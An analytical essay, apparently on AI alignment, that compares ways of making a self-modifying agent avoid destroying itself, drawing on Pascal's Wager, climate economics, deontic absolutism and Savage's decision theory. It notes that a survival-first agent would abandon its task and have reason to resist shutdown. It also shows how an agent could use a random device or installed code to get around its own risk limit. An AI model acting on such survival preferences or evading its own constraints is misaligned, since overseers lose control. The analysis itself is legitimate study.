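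The Axionic papers list this among the problems that exclusion solves. According to *Axionic Alignment — Interlude II* (2025), once kernel destruction has no defined value, "Pascal-style bribery no longer applies" and even an infinite reward can't outweigh the loss of the kernel. This holds for an agent that strictly excludes Wipe. But the stranger could ask for something other than deletion, such as everything the agent will ever produce, and exclusion doesn't rule out agreeing to that.

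A ceiling on utility can stop the agent from accepting either offer. Suppose units beyond the first 1,000 add nothing to the agent's utility. Wipe is then worth at most 1,000 − 5,000 = −4,000, whatever the stranger promises, so the agent still upgrades. A one-in-a-million chance of a trillion units is worth at most 0.001, so the agent won't hand over its output for that.

If the ceiling is M and Keep is available, the penalty D must exceed M − 10 to defeat every bribe. But the agent chooses Upgrade over Keep only if D is less than 9,980, so both conditions can hold only if M is below 9,990. With a ceiling of a million, a penalty that defeats every bribe also makes the agent refuse any upgrade from 10 units to 20 with a crash risk above about 1 in 100,000. A designer who wants the agent to care about very large quantities therefore has to accept that it will either take some bribes or miss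 many upgrades.

Even a well-chosen ceiling doesn't stop the agent from accepting a risk of deletion in exchange for a reward. With a ceiling of 1,000 and a penalty of 5,000, it would accept a risk of nearly one in five for the largest useful bribe, if the bribe is paid whether or not it is deleted. Given continuity, for any reward the agent wants, there is some nonzero risk of destruction that it will accept to get it.

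The stronger objection to ceilings is that they may misrepresent what the designer cares about. If the units are doses of a vaccine, an agent with a ceiling of 1,000 prefers a guaranteed 1,000 doses to a 99.9 percent chance of a million. A utility function that flattens gradually is less crude, but it must also treat the later doses as nearly worthless. Still, the designer may have no acceptable alternative, because unlimited utility causes problems even when nobody offers a bribe.

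### Why unlimited utility breaks down

Suppose an agent considers an infinite list of hypotheses. The first has probability 1/2 and predicts 2 units of utility, the second has probability 1/4 and predicts 4 units, and so on. Each hypothesis contributes 1 unit to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Giving much lower probabilities to the hypotheses that predict very large utilities might avoid this.

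De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, shows that this doesn't work for agents like AIXI. He assumes that the agent gives some probability to every computable environment, and that a program can calculate a lower bound on each probability. He also assumes that utility is unbounded, and that for any target utility a program can find a sequence of percepts worth at least that much.

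The largest number that any of the first n programs on some list prints before halting exceeds any computable function of n infinitely often. For each n, de Blanc constructs an environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen so far and then delivers at least that much utility. The environment's probability has a positive, computable lower bound, so for infinitely many n the utility exceeds the reciprocal of that bound. In those cases, probability times utility is at least 1, which makes the expected utility infinite or undefined. The environments deliver their utility whatever the agent does, so the result holds for every policy.

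The same argument works with the signs reversed. If utility has no lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is minus infinity or undefined. If it has no limit in either direction, both results apply, so every policy's expected utility is undefined.

Subtracting a finite penalty from an infinite or undefined sum changes nothing. Excluding self-destruction doesn't help either, because Keep has the same problem as Wipe. An exclusion agent of this kind therefore needs bounded utility as much as a penalty agent does. Once utility is bounded, an agent with a large enough penalty will refuse every bribe for certain deletion, which removes much of the advantage that *Interlude II* claims for exclusion.

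The theorem assumes that utility is defined over percepts, which de Blanc himself calls philosophically questionable. He compares this to caring about how one perceives one's family and not about the family. The theorem also would not apply to an agent that ruled out all but finitely many environments. But such an agent would have to be certain that every other environment is impossible, and an agent meant to learn about an unfamiliar world has little basis for that certainty.

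### One chance in a billion

If no finite penalty defeats every bribe, a designer could make the penalty infinite. With the crash at minus infinity, Wipe is worth minus infinity for every finite B. Upgrade is too, because 0.001 times minus infinity is minus infinity. Keep is worth 10, so the agent leaves its code alone.

This works only if Keep is perfectly safe. Suppose that, even when the agent changes nothing, there is one chance in a billion that a hardware fault corrupts its code beyond repair. Then the expected utility of Keep is

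0.999999999 × 10 + 0.000000001 × (−∞) = −∞.

All three options now have the same value, so by its calculation the agent has no reason to prefer a one-in-a-billion risk of destruction to certain destruction. The infinite penalty has therefore removed the preference it was meant to protect.

The same problem arises in Pascal's Wager. Pascal argued that if there is any chance that God exists and rewards believers with infinite happiness, then believing has infinite expected utility and everyone should try to believe. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, argues that the conclusion doesn't follow even if all of Pascal's premises are true. A person could toss a coin and try to believe only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this plan has the same expected utility as trying to believe outright. So does a plan to believe only if a lottery ticket wins. So does any other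 act, because someone who goes out for a beer, for example, might still end up a believer. Infinite utility makes the size of the probability irrelevant, so Pascal needs only a small chance that God exists, but for the same reason his argument can't favor trying to believe over any other act.

The same problem arises when the infinite value is negative. If Keep carries any risk of deletion, its expected utility is already negative infinity, so a plan to roll a die and delete itself on a six would be no worse for the agent. Hájek's most general version of the argument assumes that a rational agent gives zero probability only to contradictions, which some philosophers deny. But the argument needs only the assumption that each available option carries some risk, which is hard to dispute for a physical machine.

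Hájek considers several ways to repair the Wager, and some of them also work for an infinite penalty on self-destruction. One, which he attributes to George Schlesinger, is to break ties by probability. Among options that are all worth minus infinity, the agent would pick the one least likely to destroy it. Hájek objects that Pascal didn't state this principle, but that doesn't matter to a designer, who can add it.

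Another approach is to replace ordinary infinity with a surreal number, from a number system that the mathematician John Conway invented. The system includes a number ω that is larger than every ordinary number but still obeys ordinary arithmetic, so half of ω is less than ω. If destruction subtracts ω units, Keep is worth about 10 − 0.000000001 × ω, Upgrade is worth 19.98 − 0.001 × ω, and Wipe is worth B − ω. The agent can rank these options, and Keep comes first.

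Hájek also describes a finite version, which takes the smallest probability that any believer or doubter has ever given to God's existence and makes the reward large enough to persuade even that person. A designer could do something similar with the smallest risk that the agent's software can represent. If that is one in a billion, a penalty of 10 billion units would make the agent refuse any crash risk it can represent for a gain from 10 units to 20. The penalty works like an infinite one for this choice, but still lets the agent compare options when none is safe. A bigger gain would need a bigger penalty, so the designer would again need a ceiling.

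### The dismal theorem

Economists have had a similar argument about climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much consumption society should give up today to secure one extra unit about two centuries from now. In his model, the value of that extra unit rises without limit as future consumption approaches zero, so the answer depends on how likely the worst collapses in consumption are.

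Nobody has observed such collapses, so we have to estimate their probability from a limited record of milder events. Weitzman shows that when people must use finite data to estimate how widely outcomes can vary, extreme outcomes are more probable than a bell curve would imply. As the scale of the disaster grows, its probability falls more slowly than the value of the extra unit rises, so the amount society should give up is infinite.

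To get a finite answer, he sets a floor on consumption at the level where civilisation dies, and ties that floor to the value people place on avoiding that outcome. His dismal theorem is that the amount society should pay grows without limit as this value does. If the value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, roughly what studies find for an individual life, the floor is 1 percent of present consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1 percent. He doesn't claim to know the right figure for a civilisation.

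Nordhaus (2009) replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. A later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), illustrates the objection with an asteroid that might wipe out humanity and would cost $10 trillion to deflect. If extinction has a utility of minus infinity, society should pay even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic and proposes treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

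He also looks at how often economies have collapsed, using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. In his simplified model, the infinite result holds only if people are far more averse to risk than economists usually find. With a typical estimate for the distribution of past collapses, the standard measure of risk aversion must be at least 4, while Weitzman treats 2 as plausible. But past wars and depressions may be a poor guide to an entirely new kind of catastrophe, so this evidence against Weitzman is weaker than the asteroid example.

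The two economists disagree less than they first appear to. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009), Weitzman agrees that society wouldn't pay an infinite amount. He argues that removing the infinity is easy but doesn't help much, because the finite answer still depends on where one puts the floor or cuts off the tail, and nobody has a good basis for choosing.

Nordhaus's objection to infinite penalties seems right for self-modification. An agent that uses all its resources to avoid a negligible risk of crashing is useless, and may be worse than useless if this does damage elsewhere. The crash in Upgrade is a single outcome with a stated probability, so a finite penalty gives a finite expected loss. Weitzman's theorem depends on an endless series of worse and worse disasters, which Upgrade doesn't include.

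But Weitzman's reply applies fully to D. Raising the penalty from 1,000 to a million lowers the greatest acceptable crash risk from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000. If the agent estimates the risk of an upgrade at 1 in 5,000, its decision depends entirely on which of the two penalties the designer picked.

### Survival first, then utility

A designer can also use more than one number to represent an agent's preferences. Melvin Hausner's "Multidimensional Utilities" (1954) shows that if an agent satisfies the usual axioms except continuity, its preferences can be represented by a list of numbers, called a vector, instead of a single utility. The agent then uses a lexical ranking to compare gambles. It prefers the gamble with the higher expected value in the first entry and considers the second entry only if the first are equal, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter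 only when the first letters match.

Let the first entry be 1 if the agent survives and 0 if it doesn't, so the entry's expected value is the probability of survival. Let the second be the number of units. The table includes Keep's one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal fault.

| Option | Finite penalty of 5,000 | Infinite penalty | Lexical ranking (survival, units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | about 10 | −∞ | (0.999999999, 10) |
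| Upgrade | 14.98 | −∞ | (0.999, 19.98) |
| Wipe | B − 5,000 | −∞ | (0, B) |
| Choice | Upgrade, or Wipe if B is above 5,014.98 | no ranking | Keep |

The lexical agent avoids the tie and refuses any bribe for certain deletion, because no number of units makes up for a lower chance of survival. Hájek uses the same structure in another of his repairs of the Wager, ranking options first by "heavenly" value and then by "earthly" value. He points out that it isn't quite equivalent to the surreal version. If a crash has an infinitely small probability of 1/ω, a penalty of ω gives an expected loss of 1 unit, which a good upgrade can outweigh, but the lexical agent still refuses the upgrade. The two rankings agree for ordinary probabilities.

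The second entry rarely affects the lexical agent's choice, because an agent that estimates survival from temperatures, voltages and people's behaviour will almost never find two options with exactly equal probabilities. Suppose the agent can stop its production line, which keeps its processor cooler and reduces the chance of a fatal fault from 1 in a billion to 0.9 in a billion. Stopping is worth (0.9999999991, 0), so the agent stops and never makes another unit. In practice it maximises its own survival, whatever its designer built it to make. It would also have a reason to resist being switched off.

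Often the difference between two estimates will be smaller than the error in either of them, so that noise in the ninth decimal place overrules a large difference in output. The obvious remedy is to ignore small differences in survival. But suppose the agent ignores any difference below 0.0007 and faces these options:

- option 1 has a survival probability of 0.9990 and yields 10 units
- option 2 has a survival probability of 0.9985 and yields 20 units
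- option 3 has a survival probability of 0.9980 and yields 30 units

The agent prefers option 2 to option 1, and option 3 to option 2, because each time the difference in survival is too small to count and the higher-numbered option yields more. But it prefers option 1 to option 3, because the difference in survival between those two is large enough to count. These preferences form a cycle, so a trader could charge the agent a small fee for each step around it.

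Rounding every survival probability to three decimal places avoids the circle. The agent treats 0.99951 and 0.99999 as equal, but prefers 0.99951 to 0.99949 regardless of output. This rule is consistent, but it is hard to see why anyone would want it.

It might be better for the first entry to record whether the agent destroys itself by its own modification, rather than whether it survives in general. Hardware faults would no longer count, and ordinary actions that leave the code alone would tie at zero risk, so the number of units would decide between them. This is closer to what McFadzean wants from exclusion. But he also rules out actions that predictably expose the kernel to attack, and almost any action slightly changes the chance of an attack. Including those chances in the first entry would remove the ties again, while leaving them out would give the agent no lexical reason to guard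 against attack.

### What the number buys

A finite penalty gives the agent a reason to take precautions. Suppose it can test the new code first, which uses up 1 of the 20 units and halves the crash risk to 0.0005. Without a penalty, the tested upgrade is worth 18.99 and the untested one 19.98, so the agent skips the test. With a penalty of 5,000, the tested upgrade is worth 16.49 and the untested one 14.98, so the agent runs the test. Under strict exclusion, neither version has a value, so testing helps only if it removes the risk completely.

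The same goes for accidents that the agent can't fully prevent. Suppose one kind of crash leaves 1,000 finished units in the warehouse and another destroys them. With a penalty of 5,000, these outcomes are worth −4,000 and −5,000, so the agent has a reason to steer toward the first. A lexical agent ranks them the same way if it is equally likely to survive either course of action. It can also accept a patch that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a fatal crash if the patch removes a 1-in-100 chance of a fatal intrusion. An infinite penalty makes all of these choices ties unless it is modified in one of the ways described above.

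A designer who uses a finite penalty has to choose a number for how bad destruction is. One way is to start from the highest acceptable risk. A designer who would accept a crash risk of up to 1 in 1,000 for an upgrade from 10 units to 20 has implicitly chosen a penalty of 9,980. The same designer may feel that 1 in 1,000 is still the limit when the upgrade yields 2,000 units, which implies a penalty of 1,988,000. No single finite penalty fits both answers, so a designer who wants the same risk limit whatever the reward would need to set that limit directly.

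If the penalty for deletion is finite, a large enough benefit may outweigh it. When utility is bounded, the designer can set the penalty high enough that no benefit outweighs certain deletion, but the agent will still accept some risk of deletion for a good enough offer. Whether that is a defect depends on the offer. Most designers would want an agent to accept a small chance of crashing to deliver a much larger supply of vaccine, but not to accept the same chance because a stranger has promised it a trillion units. The penalty is the same in both cases, so the difference has to come from how well the agent judges the offer.

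## Exclusion when every action carries some risk

A designer who leaves self-destruction without a value doesn't have to choose a penalty for it, and the agent will never choose certain deletion, however many units it is offered. But every option on a real machine carries some risk. If a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash leaves Upgrade without an expected utility, a one-in-a-billion chance of a hardware fault does the same to Keep. No option is then admissible, and the agent has no basis for choosing.

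### How a missing value spreads

A gambling game shows how little it takes to spoil an expected value. In the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek (2004) introduced in *Vexing expectations*, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, 2^n/n dollars change hands. The player receives the money if n is odd and pays it if n is even. The probability of stopping at toss n is 1/2^n, so the expected value is

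1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

Added in this order, the terms sum to about 0.69. If we take two negative terms after each positive one, the series becomes 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + … and sums to half that, although each term still appears once. Other orders can give any total, including plus or minus infinity. Nothing about the game makes one order the correct one, so the game has no expected value.

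Suppose Keep carries a one-in-a-million chance of having to play the Pasadena game. Keep's expected value would be 0.999999 × 10 plus a millionth of the game's expected value, which doesn't exist, so Keep has no expected value either. Lowering the chance to one in a trillion doesn't help, because a trillionth of each term still leaves a series that can add up to any number, depending on the order of its terms.

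Mark Colyvan replied that the choice of whether to play the Pasadena game is ill-posed. *Perplexing expectations* (Hájek and Nover 2006) defends it as a proper question, but grants that the usual axioms don't settle what the game is worth. Nobody has to play the Pasadena game, so a theorist who agrees with Colyvan can set it aside, but a designer can't do that with Keep, because the agent has to do something and doing nothing is also risky.

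Colyvan also recommends using dominance, preferring an option that is better however things turn out. A Pasadena game that pays a dollar more at every toss is clearly better than the original, even though neither has an expected value. Similarly, suppose the agent can make 10 or 11 units without touching its code, and the same hardware fault threatens both plans. Making 11 is better if there is no fault, and both plans end the same way if there is one, so the agent can choose 11. But dominance can't compare Keep with Upgrade, because Upgrade crashes in some states where Keep would have been fine, and in those states Upgrade has no defined value to compare with Keep's.

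### A tolerance for small risks

In *Agency as Semantic Constraint*, McFadzean accepts that strict admissibility is "physically unrealizable" and replaces it with a limit on risk. The kernel-risk of an action a in state s is the probability that it leads to a future in which the agent has lost the structure it needs to evaluate anything:

r(a, s) = Pr(K = 0 | a, s).

An action is ε-admissible if r(a, s) is at most ε(s). He describes this tolerance as a fixed part of the agent's architecture. It allows for hardware faults, adversaries and other uncertainty that nobody can remove, so it can't fall below a physical floor, ε_min, however intelligent the agent becomes. Better prediction changes the agent's estimate of r but not ε.

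McFadzean also wants to avoid the lexical agent's habit of sacrificing everything for a tiny gain in safety, which he calls bunker behaviour. So he compares two actions in one of two ways:

- If either action has a risk above ε, the agent prefers the one with the lower risk.
- If both risks are at or below ε, it prefers the one with the higher value, U.

With a tolerance of 0.001, Upgrade narrowly qualifies, and the agent chooses it because it yields 20 units to Keep's 10. With a tolerance of 0.0005, the agent chooses Keep. Wipe ranks last in both cases, whatever B is. The agent also keeps its production line running, because the tiny gain in safety from stopping it no longer affects its choice.

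Allowing a small tolerance for risk improves on strict exclusion and gives the agent some reason to take precautions. If an upgrade has a crash risk of 0.0015, the agent prefers Keep, but a test that halves the risk brings the upgrade within the tolerance.

Choosing ε seems to involve a value judgement, although McFadzean says it does not. The physical floor only determines how low the tolerance can be, so the designer still has to choose a value. If ordinary operation carries a one-in-a-billion risk, a designer could set ε at that level, and the agent would then refuse nearly every upgrade. A designer who sets it at 0.001 instead has decided that useful upgrades are worth that much danger. Choosing a finite penalty involves the same kind of decision, although a tolerance lets the designer set one limit whatever the size of the reward.

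### Excluded actions that still have a rank

McFadzean answers the question of whether the tolerance just brings back expected utility by saying that actions beyond ε are "excluded from deliberation entirely, not penalized". But the first part of his rule compares such actions by their risk. *Key Concepts*, the glossary of the Axionic project, also contains both ideas. Its entry on conditional prioritization has the agent minimise kernel-risk above ε, while another entry puts actions that violate the kernel outside the domain of evaluation.

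On a finite menu, the rule amounts to an ordinary ranking of every action. Let m be the lowest U among the actions within the tolerance, or 0 if there are none. Then give each action a score:

- U(a), if its risk is at or below ε
- m − r(a), if its risk is above ε.

The agent prefers one action to another exactly when the first has the higher score. If both actions are within the tolerance, the one with the higher U has the higher score. If both are beyond it, the one with the lower risk has the higher score. If only one is within the tolerance, it has the lower risk, so the rule ranks it higher, and its score is at least m while the other's is below m. Since the scores are numbers, any two actions can be compared and the preferences can't form a cycle.

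McFadzean can still say that the destroyed future has no utility, because the scores apply to actions, not outcomes. But the agent now ranks destructive actions at the bottom instead of treating them as incomparable, and it ranks certain deletion last, as a penalty agent would.

The ranking also changes abruptly at the limit. With ε at 0.001, an upgrade that yields 2,000 units at a risk of 0.0011 ranks below Keep, but the same upgrade at a risk of 0.001 would rank far above it. The riskier upgrade also ranks below an action that yields nothing at a risk of 0.00105, because units don't count once an action's risk exceeds ε.

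### What a crash counts for below the limit

The agent maximises U among the actions whose risk of a crash is within the tolerance, but one of these actions can still end in a crash. McFadzean's rule doesn't specify how to count a crash when calculating U, and different ways of counting it can change which action the agent chooses.

Suppose ε is 0.001 and the agent can choose between two upgrades. (The figures here and below are invented, not McFadzean's.) The careful upgrade yields 20 units with a crash risk of 0.0001, and the quick one yields 20.01 units with a crash risk of 0.0009.

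| How U treats a crash | Careful upgrade | Quick upgrade | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out and averages over survival | 20 | 20.01 | Quick |
| Counts it as 0 units | 19.998 | 19.992 | Careful |
| Counts it as 0 units minus a penalty of 5,000 | 19.498 | 15.492 | Careful |

Averaging over survival seems closest to what McFadzean intends, since the other two rows assign a value to destruction. But the agent then accepts nine times the crash risk for a hundredth of a unit. An ordinary expected utility maximiser would make that choice only if it valued a crash at more than about 7.5 units, three quarters of what Keep yields. So leaving the crash out of the average has the same effect as giving it a fairly high value. The same normalisation would make AIXI overlook fatal crashes, though here it applies only to risks below the limit.

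This may not matter if ε is one in a billion, because the designer can ignore differences that small. But a tolerance that low rules out Upgrade. If the tolerance is high enough to allow useful upgrades, the designer probably cares whether the agent runs a risk of 0.0001 or 0.0009, and needs a finite penalty for risks within the tolerance to make the agent weigh that difference.

### Mixing in a harmless option

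The two-regime rule also conflicts with the axiom of independence, one of the assumptions behind expected utility. If an agent prefers A to B, independence requires it to prefer a gamble between A and some third option C to a gamble with the same odds between B and C. The reasoning is that C is equally likely in both gambles, so only the difference between A and B should matter.

Take ε as 0.001 again, and suppose that:

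- A yields 5 units with no risk
- B yields 10 units with a crash risk of 0.0012
- C yields 0 units with no risk.

B is over the limit, so the agent prefers A. Now suppose one gamble uses a fair coin to decide between A and C, and another uses it to decide between B and C. The gamble with A is worth 2.5 units. The gamble with B has a crash risk of 0.0006, which is within the limit, and is worth about 5 units whether U counts the crash as 0 or leaves it out. So the agent prefers the gamble with B.

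The agent is therefore inconsistent over time. Before the coin toss, it wants to do B if the coin lands heads. After heads, B has its full risk of 0.0012, so the agent does A. It could avoid this by installing code, before the toss, that carries out B on heads. Installing the code has a total crash risk of 0.0006 and a higher U than leaving its code unchanged, so the agent would choose to do this under the two-regime rule. An agent that follows the rule can therefore have a reason to stop following it, which is awkward for a proposal about reflective stability.

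McFadzean might object that the new code bypasses the evaluator. But the agent doesn't need to edit itself, since it could use any device that triggers B on heads. It can even use randomness to get around the limit. It refuses B, but it will switch on a device that rolls a die and does A on a six and B otherwise. The device's crash risk is 5/6 × 0.0012 = 0.001, just within the tolerance, and it yields about 9.2 units against A's 5.

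Violating independence isn't always a decisive flaw. Many people violate it in a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, and some theorists think their choices are reasonable. But the violation is hard to fix here because, by Hausner's theorem, an agent that gives up only continuity must still rank gambles by ordinary expected utility or lexically. McFadzean rejects both a penalty on destruction and a lexical ranking, so his agent has to give up independence if its ranking of gambles is complete and consistent.

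### Small risks that add up

A tolerance for the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. If an agent makes 1,000 changes to itself, each admissible when made and each with a crash risk of 0.001, its chance of surviving them all is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent.

The agent may gain little from taking these risks. If U leaves out crashes, any improvement, however small, justifies a change whose risk is within the tolerance. A thousand upgrades that each add a hundredth of a unit would raise output from 20 units to 30, but would probably destroy the agent. An agent that assigns crashes a penalty of 5,000 would refuse all of them, because the risk of a crash lowers its expected utility by about 5 units per upgrade. It may still run large risks over its lifetime, but only if the gain from each step outweighs that step's expected penalty.

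A designer could instead apply the tolerance to the agent's whole future. A total of 0.001 spread over 1,000 changes allows a risk of about one in a million for each. But the risk from ordinary operation counts towards the same total. If that risk is one in a million per day, the agent reaches the total in about 1,000 days even if it makes no changes. Every action would then exceed the limit, and the agent would do nothing except minimise risk, which is the bunker behaviour that the rule was supposed to prevent.

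The agent could also consider only the risks it hasn't yet taken. It would then reject a plan to install 1,000 upgrades in a row, because the plan has a 63 percent chance of ending in a crash, but it would accept each upgrade if it considered them one at a time. Its verdict would therefore depend on whether the same changes are described as one act or as many.

### Absolute prohibitions under uncertainty

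Moral philosophers have found the same problems in absolutism, the view that some kinds of act are wrong however much good they would do. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, consider a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows whether he is endangering them on purpose. In their example, an absolutist may allow shooting him if he is, but forbids it if he is doing so by accident.

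Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) describes three ways to deal with such uncertainty, and each corresponds to a version of exclusion.

A theory with zero tolerance forbids any act with any chance of being the forbidden kind. Huemer's example is an absolute duty to keep promises. Anything you do might break a promise you have forgotten, so under this duty everything you do is wrong. Strict exclusion leaves the agent in much the same position when every action carries some risk of self-destructive self-modification.

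With maximal tolerance, the prohibition applies only when a violation is certain, which is almost never. An agent designed this way would refuse Wipe but could accept a bribe to take an action that would delete it with probability 0.999999.

The remaining view sets a threshold between 0 and 1, as McFadzean does. Huemer argues that this view violates a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if it is appropriate to do each of two things whether or not you do the other, then it should be appropriate to do both. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases like a bomb that you can defuse by cutting either of two wires but that explodes if you cut both. Two upgrades with separate crash risks of 0.0008 don't interact in that way. Each is within a tolerance of 0.001, but their combined risk of about 0.0016 exceeds it.

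An absolutist could reply that the threshold applies to series of acts as well as to single ones. Huemer tests this with criminal trials, assuming an absolute ban on punishing the innocent. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the threshold, over millions of trials they will almost certainly punish someone innocent, so this rule would forbid nearly any system of criminal justice. If each person counts only their own past acts, the standard of proof depends on who is on the jury. One jury might need to be 95 percent sure of guilt, while another might need to be 99 percent sure because it has already convicted someone who had a 4 percent chance of being innocent.

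The jury problem also arises for self-modification. An agent that has installed many upgrades would have to refuse one that a fresh copy of the same program could accept, even though the old agent has survived its earlier risks and both now face the same danger.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch defend the threshold in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008). They argue that a constraint like the one against killing protects individuals, so we should consider the risk to each person and not add up risks to different people. In the case of the two doubtful skiers, we should therefore judge the risk to each skier separately. Their view also allows a justice system that will certainly punish some innocent people, as long as the risk to each of them is low.

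Huemer objects that a limit on the risk to each person allows terrible acts if the victims are picked at random. With a threshold of 10 percent, a soldier who could end a war by shooting the enemy leader's brother may not do so if there is a 10.1 percent chance that the brother is an innocent non-combatant. But he may have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people, because each of them faced a risk of only 10 percent. The die-rolling device is a small-scale case of the same loophole.

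The appeal to individuals doesn't help with self-modification, whatever its merits in ethics. Huemer points out that it fails when several acts endanger the same person, though he says such cases are less common than risks spread over many people. But when an agent rewrites itself, every case is like this, because each upgrade endangers the same agent.

In "Action, Deontology, and Risk" (2017), Sergio Tenenbaum replies that someone who doesn't know whether an act will kill has essentially different actions available from someone who does know. He therefore rejects the idea that a risky act is just a weaker version of the forbidden one. If the same holds for Wipe and Upgrade, deleting yourself and installing code that might crash are different acts, so a designer could exclude the first without having any rule about the second. I expect many designers would find that natural.

 

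The proposal does not say how to treat an upgrade with a 90 percent chance of a fatal crash. Either the agent may install it for a large enough gain, or the designer has to exclude upgrades above some level of risk, which brings the threshold back.

A related proposal excludes only acts that aim at destruction, since an agent may know its own aims better than it knows what will happen. Huemer considers a similar defence of absolutism and tests it on a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The pilot says he wasn't trying to harm innocent people, because his plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been a soldier. Huemer thinks this excuse must fail. An agent that accepts Wipe could offer the same excuse, since it wants the B units and its plan would work just as well if it somehow survived the deletion. A rule against aiming at destruction would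 therefore permit the bribes that exclusion was meant to block.

Huemer concludes that the simplest solution is to let any reason be outweighed. If a violation that is sure to happen counts against an act with weight W, a violation with probability p counts with weight p × W. Applied to self-destruction, this rule is the finite penalty. His argument is good evidence that thresholds behave strangely when an agent acts many times, but it doesn't solve the problem of bribes, which is why thresholds appeal to designers.

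### Imagining impossible consequences

Exclusion also weakens the usual justification for expected utility, which derives an agent's utilities from its preferences. Leonard Savage did this in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) without assuming probabilities in advance. In his system, an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state of the world. If an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his postulates, we can represent those preferences with a probability for each event and a utility for each consequence. His proof requires a very rich set of acts.

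For example, Savage assumes that we can combine any two acts, following one if some event happens and the other if it doesn't. If we allow only acts whose risk is within a tolerance ε, the combined act may not be allowed. Suppose one act crashes the agent only if the power fails, and another crashes it only if the cooling fails. Each failure has a probability of 0.0008, and the two never happen together. An act that follows the first if the power fails and the second otherwise will crash the agent if either failure happens, so its total risk is 0.0016. If ε is 0.001, both original acts are admissible but the combined act isn't. Strict exclusion avoids this problem because combining two perfectly safe acts gives another safe act, but a real machine has no perfectly safe acts.

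Savage's proof also requires, for every consequence, a constant act that produces it in every state. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, show how strange this is with Savage's own example of a man who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. One possible consequence is a good six-egg omelet, so some act must produce one even if the sixth egg is rotten. Similarly, "20 units, and the agent is still running" would need an act that produces it even when the new code has fatally crashed.

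The economist Robert Aumann raised the problem with Savage in a letter, published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987). His example was a man whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. The value of money to the man depends on whether she lives. Savage answered that he was willing to imagine impossible cases, such as the wife dying medically and yet returning to her husband in good health. He also said that he wouldn't mind being hanged if it did no damage to his health or reputation. He knew this sounded grotesque, but imagining such cases allowed his theory to cover the danger of being hanged.

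Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, considers what we would infer about the husband's beliefs from his bets. Suppose he thinks the operation has an even chance of success. If money would be worth half as much to him after his wife's death, he bets as though success were twice as likely as failure. If money would be worth nothing to him then, he doesn't care about winning a bet on her death, and we would conclude by Savage's method that he considers her death impossible.

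Similarly, an agent may average only over the outcomes in which it survives. As long as the risk is within its tolerance, nothing that happens after a crash affects its choices, so it acts like an agent that is certain the upgrade is safe. An observer couldn't tell from those choices alone whether it had failed to notice the danger or was built to ignore it.

Utilities can be derived without imagining a machine that runs after its own destruction. In *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu replace Savage's assumption with a much weaker one, that there are two constant acts which the agent doesn't value equally. This is enough to give a utility to every feasible consequence, as long as each act has finitely many possible consequences. A consequence is feasible if some act leads to it in an event that isn't negligible given the agent's preferences. A crash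 can meet this condition because Upgrade may lead to one. So an agent that ranks acts with a crash among their consequences, and satisfies Savage's other postulates, gives the crash a utility.

McFadzean's agent ranks such acts but violates one of those postulates, the sure-thing principle, for the same reason it violates independence. Its preferences therefore don't determine a utility for the crash. This supports his claim that the agent assigns no value to destruction, but the violation also means that the theorem doesn't apply to the agent's preferences as a whole.

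Other methods rely on hypothetical choices. Hammond (1997), in *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains*, writes that assuming the same consequences are available in every state "makes no sense" when there is a risk of death. He has the agent consider decision trees with hypothetical probabilities for the states, and even choose between such probabilities. *State-Dependent Utilities* similarly uses imaginary acts in which a separate experiment determines both the state and the prize. For Upgrade, this could mean asking whether the agent would prefer 20 units with a crash risk of 0.01 or 10 units with no risk. A penalty agent can calculate the answer. An agent that leaves the utility of destruction undefined can't use utilities to answer, because it would need to know how many units a given chance of destruction is worth.

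A designer can skip the derivation and write probabilities and utilities directly into the agent's code, whether the agent uses exclusion or a penalty. But the two-regime agent still maximises U whenever the risks are within its tolerance, and the designer then needs a reason other than Savage's theorem for making it do so.

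## When no option is safe, and when others can threaten or switch off the agent

The treatments of self-destruction are easiest to apply when at least one option is reasonably safe. Suppose instead that a fire has reached the agent's only computer and will destroy the agent whatever it does. The agent has time for one last action. It can open the warehouse doors so that people can carry out 100 finished units, or it can do nothing, and the units will burn.

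A penalty agent whose utility includes what happens after its own end values opening the doors at 100 − D and doing nothing at −D. It opens the doors for any finite D, because the penalty applies to both options. A lexical agent does the same, since its chance of survival is zero either way and the units break the tie. With an infinite penalty, both options are worth minus infinity. An agent like AIXI, which counts only the rewards it receives, values both at 0.

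Under strict exclusion, neither option has a value, so the admissible set is empty. The agent's behavior then depends on how its designer programmed that case. It might freeze or run a default routine. The designer could write a default that leaves behind as many units as possible, but to follow it the agent would have to rank futures in which it no longer exists.

McFadzean could object that the fire, not the agent, destroys the kernel, so the restriction on self-destructive acts doesn't apply. The agent could then choose 100 units over none in the usual way. But it would be assigning utilities to two futures without a kernel, which he says is impossible.

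### Minimising risk in an emergency

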